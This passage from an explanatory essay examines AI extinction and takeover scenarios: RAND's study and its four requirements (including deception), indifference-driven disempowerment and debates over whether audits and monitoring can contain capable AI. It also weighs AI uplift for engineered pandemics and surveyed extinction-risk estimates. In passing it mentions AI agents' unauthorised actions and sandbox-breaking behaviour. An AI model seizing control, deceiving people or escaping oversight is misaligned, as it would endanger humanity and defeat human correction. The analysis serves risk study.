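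The step from relative to absolute disempowerment is the weakest part of the argument. A very rich economy could feed 8 billion people with a tiny share of its output, and a superintelligence could leave the Earth alone while giving up few resources. But in both cases, whoever or whatever held power would have to choose to do so.

### Which routes end in extinction

| Route | Does anything have to aim at killing people? | How it could end |
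|---|---|---|
| AI removes people as a threat | Yes, as a means to some other goal | Extinction, or survivors who can no longer resist |
| AI takes the energy, land or materials people need | No | Extinction if it takes nearly everything |
| AI takes control but has some concern for people | No | Permanent loss of control with people alive |
| Relative disempowerment | No | People alive and perhaps prosperous, without power |
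| Absolute disempowerment | No | Poverty, severe endangerment or extinction |
| A person or group uses AI as a weapon | Yes | Survivors, unless the attack reaches everyone |

Which of these outcomes count as existential catastrophes depends on the definition, as discussed earlier.

### RAND's attempt to find a route to extinction

Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon tested part of this argument in 2025 for RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy. They tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. Vermeer (2025) explains in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they asked only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and that they did not count a collapse of civilisation as extinction.

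They examined nuclear war, disease and the deliberate heating of the planet.

| Danger | RAND's verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction | There are too few warheads to reach everyone or to contaminate all farmland |
| Pathogens | Possible, but the team could not say how likely | Isolated communities would escape unless something reached them too |
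| Ordinary greenhouse gases | Not an extinction threat | People could move to cooler regions, even to the poles |
| Much more potent greenhouse gases | A true extinction threat | Enough of them would leave nowhere habitable, and they last for centuries or longer |

Nine countries hold more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. Even if an AI could launch all of them, the team expected that this would put less ash into the atmosphere than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs did, and that some people would survive the nuclear winter.

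The team considered isolated communities a greater obstacle to extinction by disease than the limits of a pathogen's lethality. Vermeer's article calls pandemics a plausible extinction threat, but in the report passages quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team could neither determine whether extinction was likely nor rule it out.

The potent greenhouse gases came closest to disproving the hypothesis, and the report calls them "a potential falsification". But the team was unsure what AI would contribute, since the gases would be just as dangerous if people produced them. Making enough of them would also require a large industry that other people could notice.

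In all these scenarios, the team concluded, extinction would not happen by accident. An AI would need four things, and without any one of them it would fail:

- the objective of causing human extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the danger;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough to succeed;
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

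The last requirement, running without human maintainers, is especially demanding. Today's AI needs power stations, chip factories and repair crews, so an AI that killed its maintainers too early would soon stop working. It would have a reason to keep people alive until machines could do their jobs. Gradual disempowerment would remove that protection, because companies would automate those jobs for profit.

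The first requirement and the argument from indifference apply to different situations, so they don't contradict each other. RAND looked at particular weapons or pollutants used against a world that people still run. Someone would have to use them deliberately and keep going after most people had died. In the indifference argument, machines already control the land and energy, and people die because of how the machines use them. RAND's conclusion that extinction requires intent therefore holds for the scenarios it studied, but not for every way AI could cause extinction.

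According to the report, several disasters together might cause extinction even if none could alone, and survivors of one catastrophe would be more vulnerable to the next. Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally. He still opposes halting AI development because people greatly value its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. He instead favors reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases, improving disease surveillance and investing in AI safety research, measures that would also help against less extreme harms.

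### An AI that already has control

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns to reduce such risks, objected that RAND had set the wrong test, because those who seize power seldom do it by killing everyone. When Germany bombed Rotterdam in 1940, about 1,150 people died, and the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. An AI might likewise take control long before it could exterminate humanity, and it could then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

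The group also complained that RAND had considered only three dangers, although a superintelligence might think of others. This is a fair criticism of any claim that extinction is impossible, and it is hard to answer because ruling out more scenarios can't rule out those nobody has thought of.

The Dutch example has limits as well. Germany occupied the Netherlands with human soldiers and relied on Dutch officials to run much of the country. An AI would need robots, or people willing to work for it. Taking control may require much less killing than causing extinction, but it still requires power in the physical world.

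Isolated groups can wait out a virus that infects only humans, but an AI that did have that power could keep looking for them. If 800 groups survived a catastrophe and an AI found and destroyed 5% of the remaining groups each year, about 480 would be left after ten years, and the expected number would fall below one after about 130 years.

Survivors would also have children and form new groups. If the number of groups would otherwise double every 30 years, the same search would take about 240 years. If the AI found only 1% of groups a year, new groups would form faster than it could destroy them, and humanity would survive. The outcome depends much more on which process is faster than on how many people are alive at the start. The thresholds for recovery discussed earlier assume that whatever caused the disaster has stopped, or at least is not searching for survivors.

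Refuges would protect people less for the same reason. People in a stocked mine can outlast an epidemic or a nuclear winter, but not an opponent willing to wait. All this assumes that the AI aims to kill everyone. A system that aimed only to stop humanity from interfering with it might ignore a few thousand people in the mountains.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this view of AI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools. They expect AI's largest effects to take decades, because after a method is invented, companies have to turn it into products and people have to change how they work. Electric generators were in use for nearly 40 years before factories became much more productive, since owners first had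 to redesign their buildings around electric power.

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares mainly over the second premise. They argue that intelligence matters less than power, the ability to change one's environment. Many limits on an AI system's power are external. For instance, it may lack legal permission, access to machinery, or the results of an experiment that takes five years. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that a system could not remove such limits by improving its own design, so recursive self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence.

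They also think people can control AI without first giving it the right goals. Companies can audit AI systems before using them, monitor them afterwards and restrict what they can access, much as companies already do to protect computer networks. On this view, the first premise could be true without a disaster following.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the most aggressive users, not the most cautious, will determine how fast AI spreads. The group, which also wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, is mainly concerned with AI companies, governments and armed forces. A hospital may take years to approve a new system, but an AI company can use its latest model for research immediately. The group accepts that monitoring and restrictions are valuable while AI is roughly as capable as people. It compares relying on them beyond that point to using a good password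 against a national intelligence agency.

The two sides also disagree about how far AI can surpass people. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. AI Futures Project sees no reason for the limit to be at the human level, and points out that human forecasters have improved greatly since the 1980s. A later reply, *AI is not normal technology*, argues that events have already disproved some of these predictions or soon will. Even if that is right, better persuasion would not give an AI control of a power station, although it might help the AI find people who could give it that control.

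Current systems do not satisfy the second premise. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the International AI Safety Report of 2026 found that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control, partly because they would need to become much better at planning and acting alone over long periods. The unauthorised actions of AI agents in 2026 show that capable systems can pursue a task in harmful ways, but not that any system aims to destroy humanity or could do so.

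Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, the danger that an AI with the wrong goals causes a disaster, the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They consider it speculative because further research might show that the risk is zero, whereas everyone agrees that nuclear war, though also uncertain, could happen. They warn that drastic measures against superintelligence could make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, and they would rather make society more resilient to many kinds of shocks.

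AI Futures Project uses Covid-19 to answer the objection that such warnings are speculative. In early March 2020, some commentators dismissed the possibility of a global pandemic because it depended on unproven assumptions about how the virus would spread, and waiting for proof meant acting too late. One correct warning does not show that others are right, but it does show that a speculative outcome is not necessarily unlikely.

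Their positions partly concern different periods. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a world with AI far more advanced than today's and say they do not know what would come after it. They have a strong case that most businesses will change slowly, but Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires only that one developer build a system that escapes the external limits. To prevent that, the limits would have to hold every time.

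## How AI changes the risk of engineered pandemics

AI could increase people's ability to cause an engineered pandemic in two ways. It could let more people do what a trained virologist can already do, and it could let the most capable groups make a more harmful pathogen than anyone can make today.

### Wider access and a higher ceiling

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 groups could start a pandemic with a known pathogen, that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so in any year, and that no known pathogen could kill more than 5% of humanity. The chance of such a pandemic is then about 1% a year. If AI increases the number of groups to 1,000, the chance rises to nearly 10%. Many more people would die on average, but no single attack could kill everyone.

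Suppose instead that AI leaves the number of groups at 100 but makes the worst possible attacks deadlier, so that one attack in 1,000 would kill everyone. Pandemics would be no more frequent, but the chance of extinction would rise to 1 in 100,000 a year. If 1,000 groups had the same ability, the chance would be about 1 in 10,000 a year.

AI directly raises the risk of extinction only if it makes more dangerous pathogens possible, although giving more people the ability to make pathogens multiplies the danger once some of those pathogens could cause extinction. If an AI system had solved Aum Shinrikyo's technical problems with anthrax, for example, the cult might have killed thousands of people, but anthrax hardly ever spreads from one person to another. Wider access could still contribute to extinction indirectly, since a society weakened by several pandemics might be less able to survive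 a worse one.

### A trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest public experiment on wider access, a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. In the trial, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had eight weeks to work through five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. 77 of them could use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, with safety filters switched off, while the other 76 had only the internet. Everyone had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no instructions.

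The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, but this difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

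Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. A ratio above 1 in this table means the AI group did better.

| Comparison | Success with AI relative to internet only | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Three core tasks, direct count | 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 |
| Three core tasks, combined model | 1.32 | 0.69–2.35 |
| A typical task, combined model | 1.42 | 0.74–2.62 |

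Nine successes are too few to show that AI made no difference, and two more in the AI group would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance if it tripled them.

The trial shows that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists, since 73 of the 77 people who had them failed. The estimate of 1.42 suggests a modest benefit, but its interval is also consistent with no benefit, and Hong and colleagues ran this analysis only after completion rates turned out to be low.

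Even a modest benefit could matter if it applied to every step of a long process. Suppose a novice has to complete five independent steps and has a 20% chance of success at each, or 1 in 3,125 overall. If AI multiplied each chance by 1.42, the overall chance would rise nearly sixfold, to about 1 in 540. The trial showed no sign of this compounding, since the estimated benefit for the three core tasks together was slightly lower than for a typical task. But the estimate is too uncertain to rule it out.

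Novices found it hard to get good help from the models and to recognise bad advice. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells, and both the group with AI and the group without it rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping, while the other group became more convinced that it would have helped.

The experiment was easier than a real attack in some ways, because the participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. But they had only four hours a day, while a determined group could take years. The models in the experiment are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. The trial also tested novices, so it cannot show what experts could do with AI.

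### The thresholds that developers use

AI companies assess wider access to known biological threats separately from the creation of novel weapons. OpenAI's "High" level for biology applies to a model that could help people with basic training create known threats. In July 2025, the company gave its ChatGPT agent this rating as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the agent could provide such help. The rating is therefore consistent with the results of the trial, which took place the same summer.

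Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use a known weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new one.

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, Anthropic judged that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It had some doubt about the CB-1 judgment and described its approach as conservative. Three weeks later, it reached the same two conclusions in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5.

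The negative verdict on CB-2 was not clear-cut. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, Anthropic wrote that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The company has also reworded the threshold. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' policies, records in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that an earlier version referred to helping moderately resourced teams with expert support. The new version refers to replacing a world-leading specialist, which seems a harder test to meet, although Anthropic called the change a clarification.

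CB-2 is more relevant to extinction than CB-1, but it does not exactly measure the worst harm possible. A model that replaced a leading specialist would give more teams access to the best existing expertise, but it would not necessarily let anyone make a worse disease than that specialist already could. Catastrophic damage is also far short of extinction, so a model could pass both thresholds without being able to help anyone kill every human.

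### What experts can do with AI

Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1 suggest that experts get more from AI than novices do. Biologists gave it a median score of 2 out of 4, which means it saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. No expert has yet given any of the company's models the top score, which is for help comparable to a world-leading specialist's. Mythos 5.1 rarely produced new ideas, and it made mistakes that only knowledgeable users caught.

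In a defensive exercise, five teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Each team included a biologist with a doctorate and a specialist in using AI. Two of the biologists were experts in plant disease and three were general microbiologists, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from the experts. At least in the written plans, AI had largely made up for the microbiologists' lack of expertise in plant disease, which is close to what CB-2 is meant to detect.

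Mythos 5.2, released in November, helped teams slightly more than Opus 5.5 did in exercises of this kind. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the graders' estimate that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No plan so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model does not reach CB-2, but he complains that Anthropic has not said what result would change its conclusion. He also doubts that Anthropic's methods would reveal that a model was about to reach that threshold.

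Specialised AI tools may make more harmful engineered pandemics possible sooner than chatbots do. In August 2026, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute reported that AI had designed the genomes of 16 working viruses, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. These viruses infect only bacteria and could lead to new treatments. The work shows that AI can help design a complete virus, but not whether it could predict how a new one would spread among people or how many it would kill.

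Some experts have already asked chatbots for help with potentially dangerous biological work. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) describes five cases in which people hid their countries while asking Claude for help making pathogens or toxins more dangerous. In September, CBS News reported in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose work "could support biological weapons development", though that wording does not establish that anyone was building a weapon. In every known case, a person asked for the help. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, there is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project by itself.

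### Who checks the companies' claims

Anthropic ran most of the tests of Mythos 5.1 itself, though outside organisations helped to write some of them and independent experts graded the crop exercise. METR reviewed the company's claims about automated AI research, but Anthropic did not publish a similar outside review of its conclusion about biological risk. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave Mythos 5.2 to the UK AI Security Institute, METR and a group called Frontier Design before release. Such testing is useful, but it is different from reviewing the developer's conclusions about the model.

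SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, has assessed several models before release, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, SecureBio warns that testers' access varies between developers, that developers often decide what testers may examine, and that nothing obliges developers to act on the findings. It wants the US government to require independent biological tests of any model the government buys. The European Commission and a US government centre have hired SecureBio to develop such tests.

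Safeguards on a company's own models also don't prevent misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra reports that her team found several open-weight models comparable in capability to the leading closed ones, and that removing their safeguards was cheap and easy. She adds that getting information from a model is only one small step towards an attack, because an attacker still has to obtain materials, make and test the agent, and release it.

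### How far the defences have got

The same models could help people develop vaccines and treatments, but safeguards can hinder this work too. In August 2026, Anthropic cut the number of biology requests blocked by its Fable 5 model by about 85% because the filters were stopping so much legitimate work (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The model still blocked research in fields such as virology. Vetted organisations can apply for the less restricted Mythos models, which seems a sensible compromise if the vetting works.

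Companies that make DNA to order can check each request for dangerous sequences and verify the customer's identity. In October 2025, researchers reported in *Science* that some AI-redesigned proteins could get past the screening software in computer tests. The companies had fixed their software before the paper appeared, according to Hindustan Times. However, US rules cover federally funded research but do not bind every private supplier, according to Harvard's Belfer Center, so a buyer with bad intentions can look for one that does not check.

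The Belfer Center warns that health authorities still often discover an outbreak after it has begun to spread. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) uses Covid-19 as a case study of failed monitoring and proposes a continuous system. Detecting an outbreak a few weeks earlier can make a large difference. If an outbreak doubles every week and authorities notice it at 1,000 cases, there will be about 20 million cases 100 days later if nobody slows it down. If they notice it four weeks earlier, there will be about 1.2 million cases 100 days after detection.

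**Vaccines and treatments.** RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) describes the hope that AI will speed up the discovery of new drugs. AI may also make experiments cheaper. OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory and cut the cost of making a test protein by about 40%, although people still had to keep the laboratory running.

Designing a vaccine can be quick. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within two days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, but US regulators did not authorise it until December. Trials and manufacturing took most of the time in between. An international coalition now aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. AI could help meet that target only if factories and trial sites were ready in advance. But in August 2025, the US government cancelled nearly $500 million of work on the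 type of vaccine that Moderna makes.

### Does AI favour attack or defence?

Scharfman and Strahle (2026) argue in *Biosecurity Strategy* that AI helps attackers much faster than defenders, because software improves quickly while defences such as protective equipment and clean air systems have to be built. Defenders also have to protect every country against an attacker who needs to succeed only once. If the disease is new, work on a specific vaccine can start only after someone has detected it.

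They understate how much practical work an attacker has to do. Only nine of the 153 novices in the trial completed the core tasks, even though they were given the materials and a fully equipped laboratory. Attackers also have to work in secret, so they cannot test openly on thousands of volunteers as a vaccine developer can. They cannot find out how a new disease spreads among people without starting the outbreak, so an AI system's predictions about it would remain largely untested.

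Wider access to AI will probably favour attack over defence for the next few years. Anyone can already download capable models, while screening laws and surveillance have changed little in comparison. The trial suggests that the effect on novices was small in 2025, but nobody has published a similar trial with 2026 models.

The balance between attackers and defenders is different for extinction, because defenders can fail to stop a pandemic and still keep some people alive. Masks, filtered air, stored food and isolation can protect people from an unfamiliar disease without a vaccine, and humanity could survive even if they worked for only a small share of people. Attackers would have to overcome these defences everywhere, and no public test has shown that AI enables even an expert group to do that. But the tests compare models with human specialists, so they cannot show how much a system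 that surpassed every specialist might increase the greatest harm attackers could cause. An intelligence explosion could produce such a system before governments had built the defences.

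## Estimates of extinction risk and what they measure

Most published estimates of extinction risk are people's judgements, because there are no past human extinctions to count. The best-known estimates come from two surveys, one book and a forecasting tournament.

The oldest estimates in this section come from *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), the conference survey that Millett and Snyder-Beattie used. Participants estimated how likely each of eight dangers was to kill at least a million people, at least a billion people or everyone before 2100. Ord gave his own estimates in *The Precipice* (2020).

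In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. In a summary written with the institute, Hadshar compares the AI forecasts with Ord's. In *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, Williams does the same for the disease forecasts.

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed published AI researchers four times since 2016. It released the latest results in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a news report by the Hungarian outlet Portfolio.

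All the figures in the table except Ord's are medians.

| Estimate | Respondents | Outcome and horizon | AI | Engineered pandemic | Natural pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Conference participants | Human extinction by 2100 | 5% | 2% | 0.05% |
| Ord, 2020 | Ord himself | Existential catastrophe by 2120 | 10% | 3.3% | 0.01% |
| Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters (88 for AI) | Fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.01% | 0.0018% |
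| Tournament, 2022 | 29 AI experts, 7 experts on biological risk | Fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100 | 3% | 1% | 0.01% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, no date | 5% | Not asked | Not asked |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | AI researchers (1,580 in the whole survey) | The same | 10% | Not asked | Not asked |

The median estimate for extinction from all causes by 2100 was 19% in the 2008 survey. In the tournament, it was 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Ord put the total risk of existential catastrophe at one in six.

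The highest estimate for AI is 26 times the lowest. For engineered pandemics, the highest is more than 300 times the lowest.

### From a billion deaths to extinction

The 2008 survey also shows how likely its respondents thought extinction was once a disaster had killed a billion people. Extinction would involve at least a billion deaths, so for any one respondent

chance of extinction, given a billion deaths = chance of extinction / chance of a billion deaths

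The table applies this formula to the median answers. (Molecular nanotechnology is a hypothetical way of building things atom by atom.)

| Danger | At least a billion dead | Extinction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 5% | 5% | 1 |
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 10% | 5% | 1/2 |
| Engineered pandemic | 10% | 2% | 1/5 |
| Nuclear war | 10% | 1% | 1/10 |
| Natural pandemic | 5% | 0.05% | 1/100 |

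These figures imply that a natural pandemic that killed a billion people would have a 1% chance of causing human extinction, while an AI disaster on that scale would be certain to cause it. Respondents also gave a 10% chance of AI killing at least a million people, so they did not think every AI disaster would be so extreme.

But a ratio of medians can be misleading. Suppose three people put the chance of a billion deaths from AI at 20%, 5% and 1%, and the chance of extinction at 6%, 5% and 0.01%. Both medians are 5%, so the ratio is 1, even though the first and third people think humanity would probably survive such a disaster. Sandberg and Bostrom also left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero.

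The tournament allows a similar calculation. It defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years.

| Danger | Forecasters | Catastrophe | Extinction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI | AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.25% |
| Engineered pathogens | Biological risk experts | 3% | 1% | 33% |
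| Natural pathogens | Superforecasters | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.18% |
| Natural pathogens | Biological risk experts | 0.85% | 0.01% | 1.2% |

The superforecasters ranked the three dangers in the same order as the 2008 respondents did, but their ratio for AI is far below 1. Some argued that millions of people live in very remote places and that an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill them. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* suggests that forecasters still gave AI the highest chance of causing extinction because it could hunt down survivors.

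The experts' answers give a different order, with a higher ratio for engineered pathogens than for AI. However, only seven people answered the final questions on pathogens, and different experts answered those on AI. The only result that holds in every group is that a natural pandemic is the least likely of the three catastrophes to end in extinction. The idea that an AI catastrophe would kill either everyone or hardly anyone depends mainly on the 2008 survey.

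The tournament's definition of "extinction" also differs from literal extinction. A fall to 4,000 people would count, although humanity might still recover, but a disaster that left 50,000 scattered survivors in 2095 would not, even if they had all died by 2150.

### Extinction, disempowerment and "doom"

The AI Impacts surveys covered a broader outcome than extinction alone. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reprints the 2023 question, in which researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A researcher who thought there was a 1% chance of extinction and a 9% chance that people would live on under permanent AI rule could reasonably answer 10%.

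The median answer rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, while the mean rose from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question in 2024, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The surveys do not show how much of this concern was about extinction.

News reports often blur the distinction between human extinction and loss of control to AI. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on the risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", which need not mean extinction.

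*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates of the probability of AI "doom" that range from below 0.01% (AI researcher Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). It notes that "doom" can mean extinction, existential catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. Some of the range may therefore come from people answering different questions, but different definitions could not plausibly explain all of a ten-thousandfold difference.

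"Catastrophe" can mean something milder still. In a study that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published in June 2026, 272 experts judged 18 of 24 categories of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the study counted a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or severe damage to democracy or privacy as catastrophic. Covid-19 would easily have met that definition. The tournament's AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.35%, but the two results do not necessarily conflict, because the newer study used a milder definition.

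### By when, and assuming what?

In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton said that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable, but that nobody knows how to estimate it (IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). Ord also put the risk from AI at 10%, but over a century and for a broader outcome. If a 10% risk per decade continued for a century, the total would be 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

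A forecast also depends on when the forecaster expects powerful AI to arrive. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2070. They defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or AI that transformed the economy to a similar extent.

| Forecast of extinction from AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
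|---|---|---|
| By 2100, with no assumption about AGI | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if AGI exists by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if AGI exists by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

(The first row differs from the earlier figures because it includes only people who answered the later survey.)

The superforecasters' first two figures are consistent only if they put the chance of AGI by 2070 below about 23%, since a higher chance multiplied by 1% would exceed 0.225%. This inference is loose because the figures are medians and forecasters round their answers. The second row is more relevant than the first for anyone confident that AGI will exist by 2070. Many AI researchers now expect it much earlier. In the latest AI Impacts survey, respondents gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042.

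### Who chooses to answer

The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard University gave a mean probability of 50.5% for a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey of researchers, about three times the researchers' mean. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap partly to self-selection. The wording also differed slightly, and AI advanced considerably in the two years between these surveys. Self-selection may also have affected the 2008 conference survey.

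Self-selection may affect the AI Impacts survey too. The group emailed 19,874 researchers who had published at leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and removing those invited by mistake left 1,580 people. Researchers who worry about extinction may have been more likely to reply, or less likely if they thought such surveys pointless. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less.

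In a 2026 interview series by the non-profit Palisade Research, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said it was at least 10%, which he considered absurdly high. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, and Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade admits they are not representative.

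The tournament's experts were not a random sample either. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which treats existential risk as one of its main causes. The organisers had recruited some experts through the movement's online forum and through organisations that work on existential risk. The institute told a reader of Williams's summary that its experts on biological risk were probably more worried than people at an ordinary health security conference.

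### How wording changes small probabilities

How researchers ask for a probability can affect the answer more than whom they ask. In a public survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside its tournament, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when the question asked for a percentage and 1 in 15 million when it asked for odds. The examples of other probabilities in the question may also have influenced people, so the change of format might not explain the whole gap.

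People asked for a percentage may choose a number between 1 and 99, whereas odds remind them of lotteries and lightning strikes. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, expected this to affect experts less because many had already thought their views through. That seems likely, but the public's answers differed by a factor of 750,000 between the two formats, and even a far smaller effect would matter when the estimates in dispute are 0.38% and 3%.

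Experts' answers depend on wording too. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome, depending on the question's wording. Wording had a larger effect on timelines in the 2024 survey. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* by 2042, but gave 2098 as the date when asked about automating every *occupation*. AI Impacts could not fully explain the gap.

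With probabilities this small, the choice of average also matters. Suppose 90 people put the chance of extinction at 0.01% and ten people put it at 10%. The median is 0.01%, while the mean is about 1%, a hundred times higher. The mean comes almost entirely from the ten high estimates, whose size has no effect on the median.

Practice does not help much either. A weather forecaster can learn to recognize a 10% chance of rain within a few months, but learning to distinguish 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 100,000 would take tens of thousands of similar cases.

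### What four months of debate changed

The tournament's organisers paid participants to write persuasive explanations, partly to find out whether experts and superforecasters would agree after hearing each other's reasons. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two groups still disagreed after four months of discussion, and that neither had materially changed the other's views.

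Karger and colleagues would have expected the two groups' views to converge if both had weighed the same evidence impartially. They suggest that people instead looked for evidence that supported what they already believed, since nobody could prove them wrong for decades. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried other participants were about the long term.

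Some participants blamed the format. In comments on the institute's announcement, one said written threads did not suit such complicated disagreements and would have preferred calls. Another waited so long for feedback that they forgot their own reasoning. A better format might have changed more minds, but people who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for disease and nuclear war. This suggests that they disagreed partly about how dangerous the world is in general, which arguments about AI alone would be unlikely to change.

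The estimates of extinction risk from disease did change. The organisers kept questions about extinction from pathogens out of the debate, because written arguments might have revealed dangerous information, and asked those questions privately before and after the tournament. Both groups' estimates for natural pathogens fell roughly tenfold. For engineered pathogens, the superforecasters' estimate also fell roughly tenfold, while the experts' rose slightly. Williams notes that the same changes appear among people who answered both times, so dropouts alone do not explain them.

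Participants had discussed less deadly pandemics in the meantime, which may have influenced their estimates. Still, estimates that can change tenfold within months, without direct debate, are not very stable.

### Forecasts that nobody can check

Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasters of existential risk get feedback too slowly and lack good short-term indicators. Even waiting until 2100 might do little to show whether the superforecasters or the experts had the better estimate. Humanity has a 99.62% chance of avoiding extinction from AI by then if the superforecasters are right, and a 97% chance if the experts are right, so survival would favour the superforecasters' estimate by a factor of only 1.03.

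For questions about years after 2030, the tournament used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, and the top fifth of AI experts put it at 0.24%. Both figures are far below the medians for their full groups.

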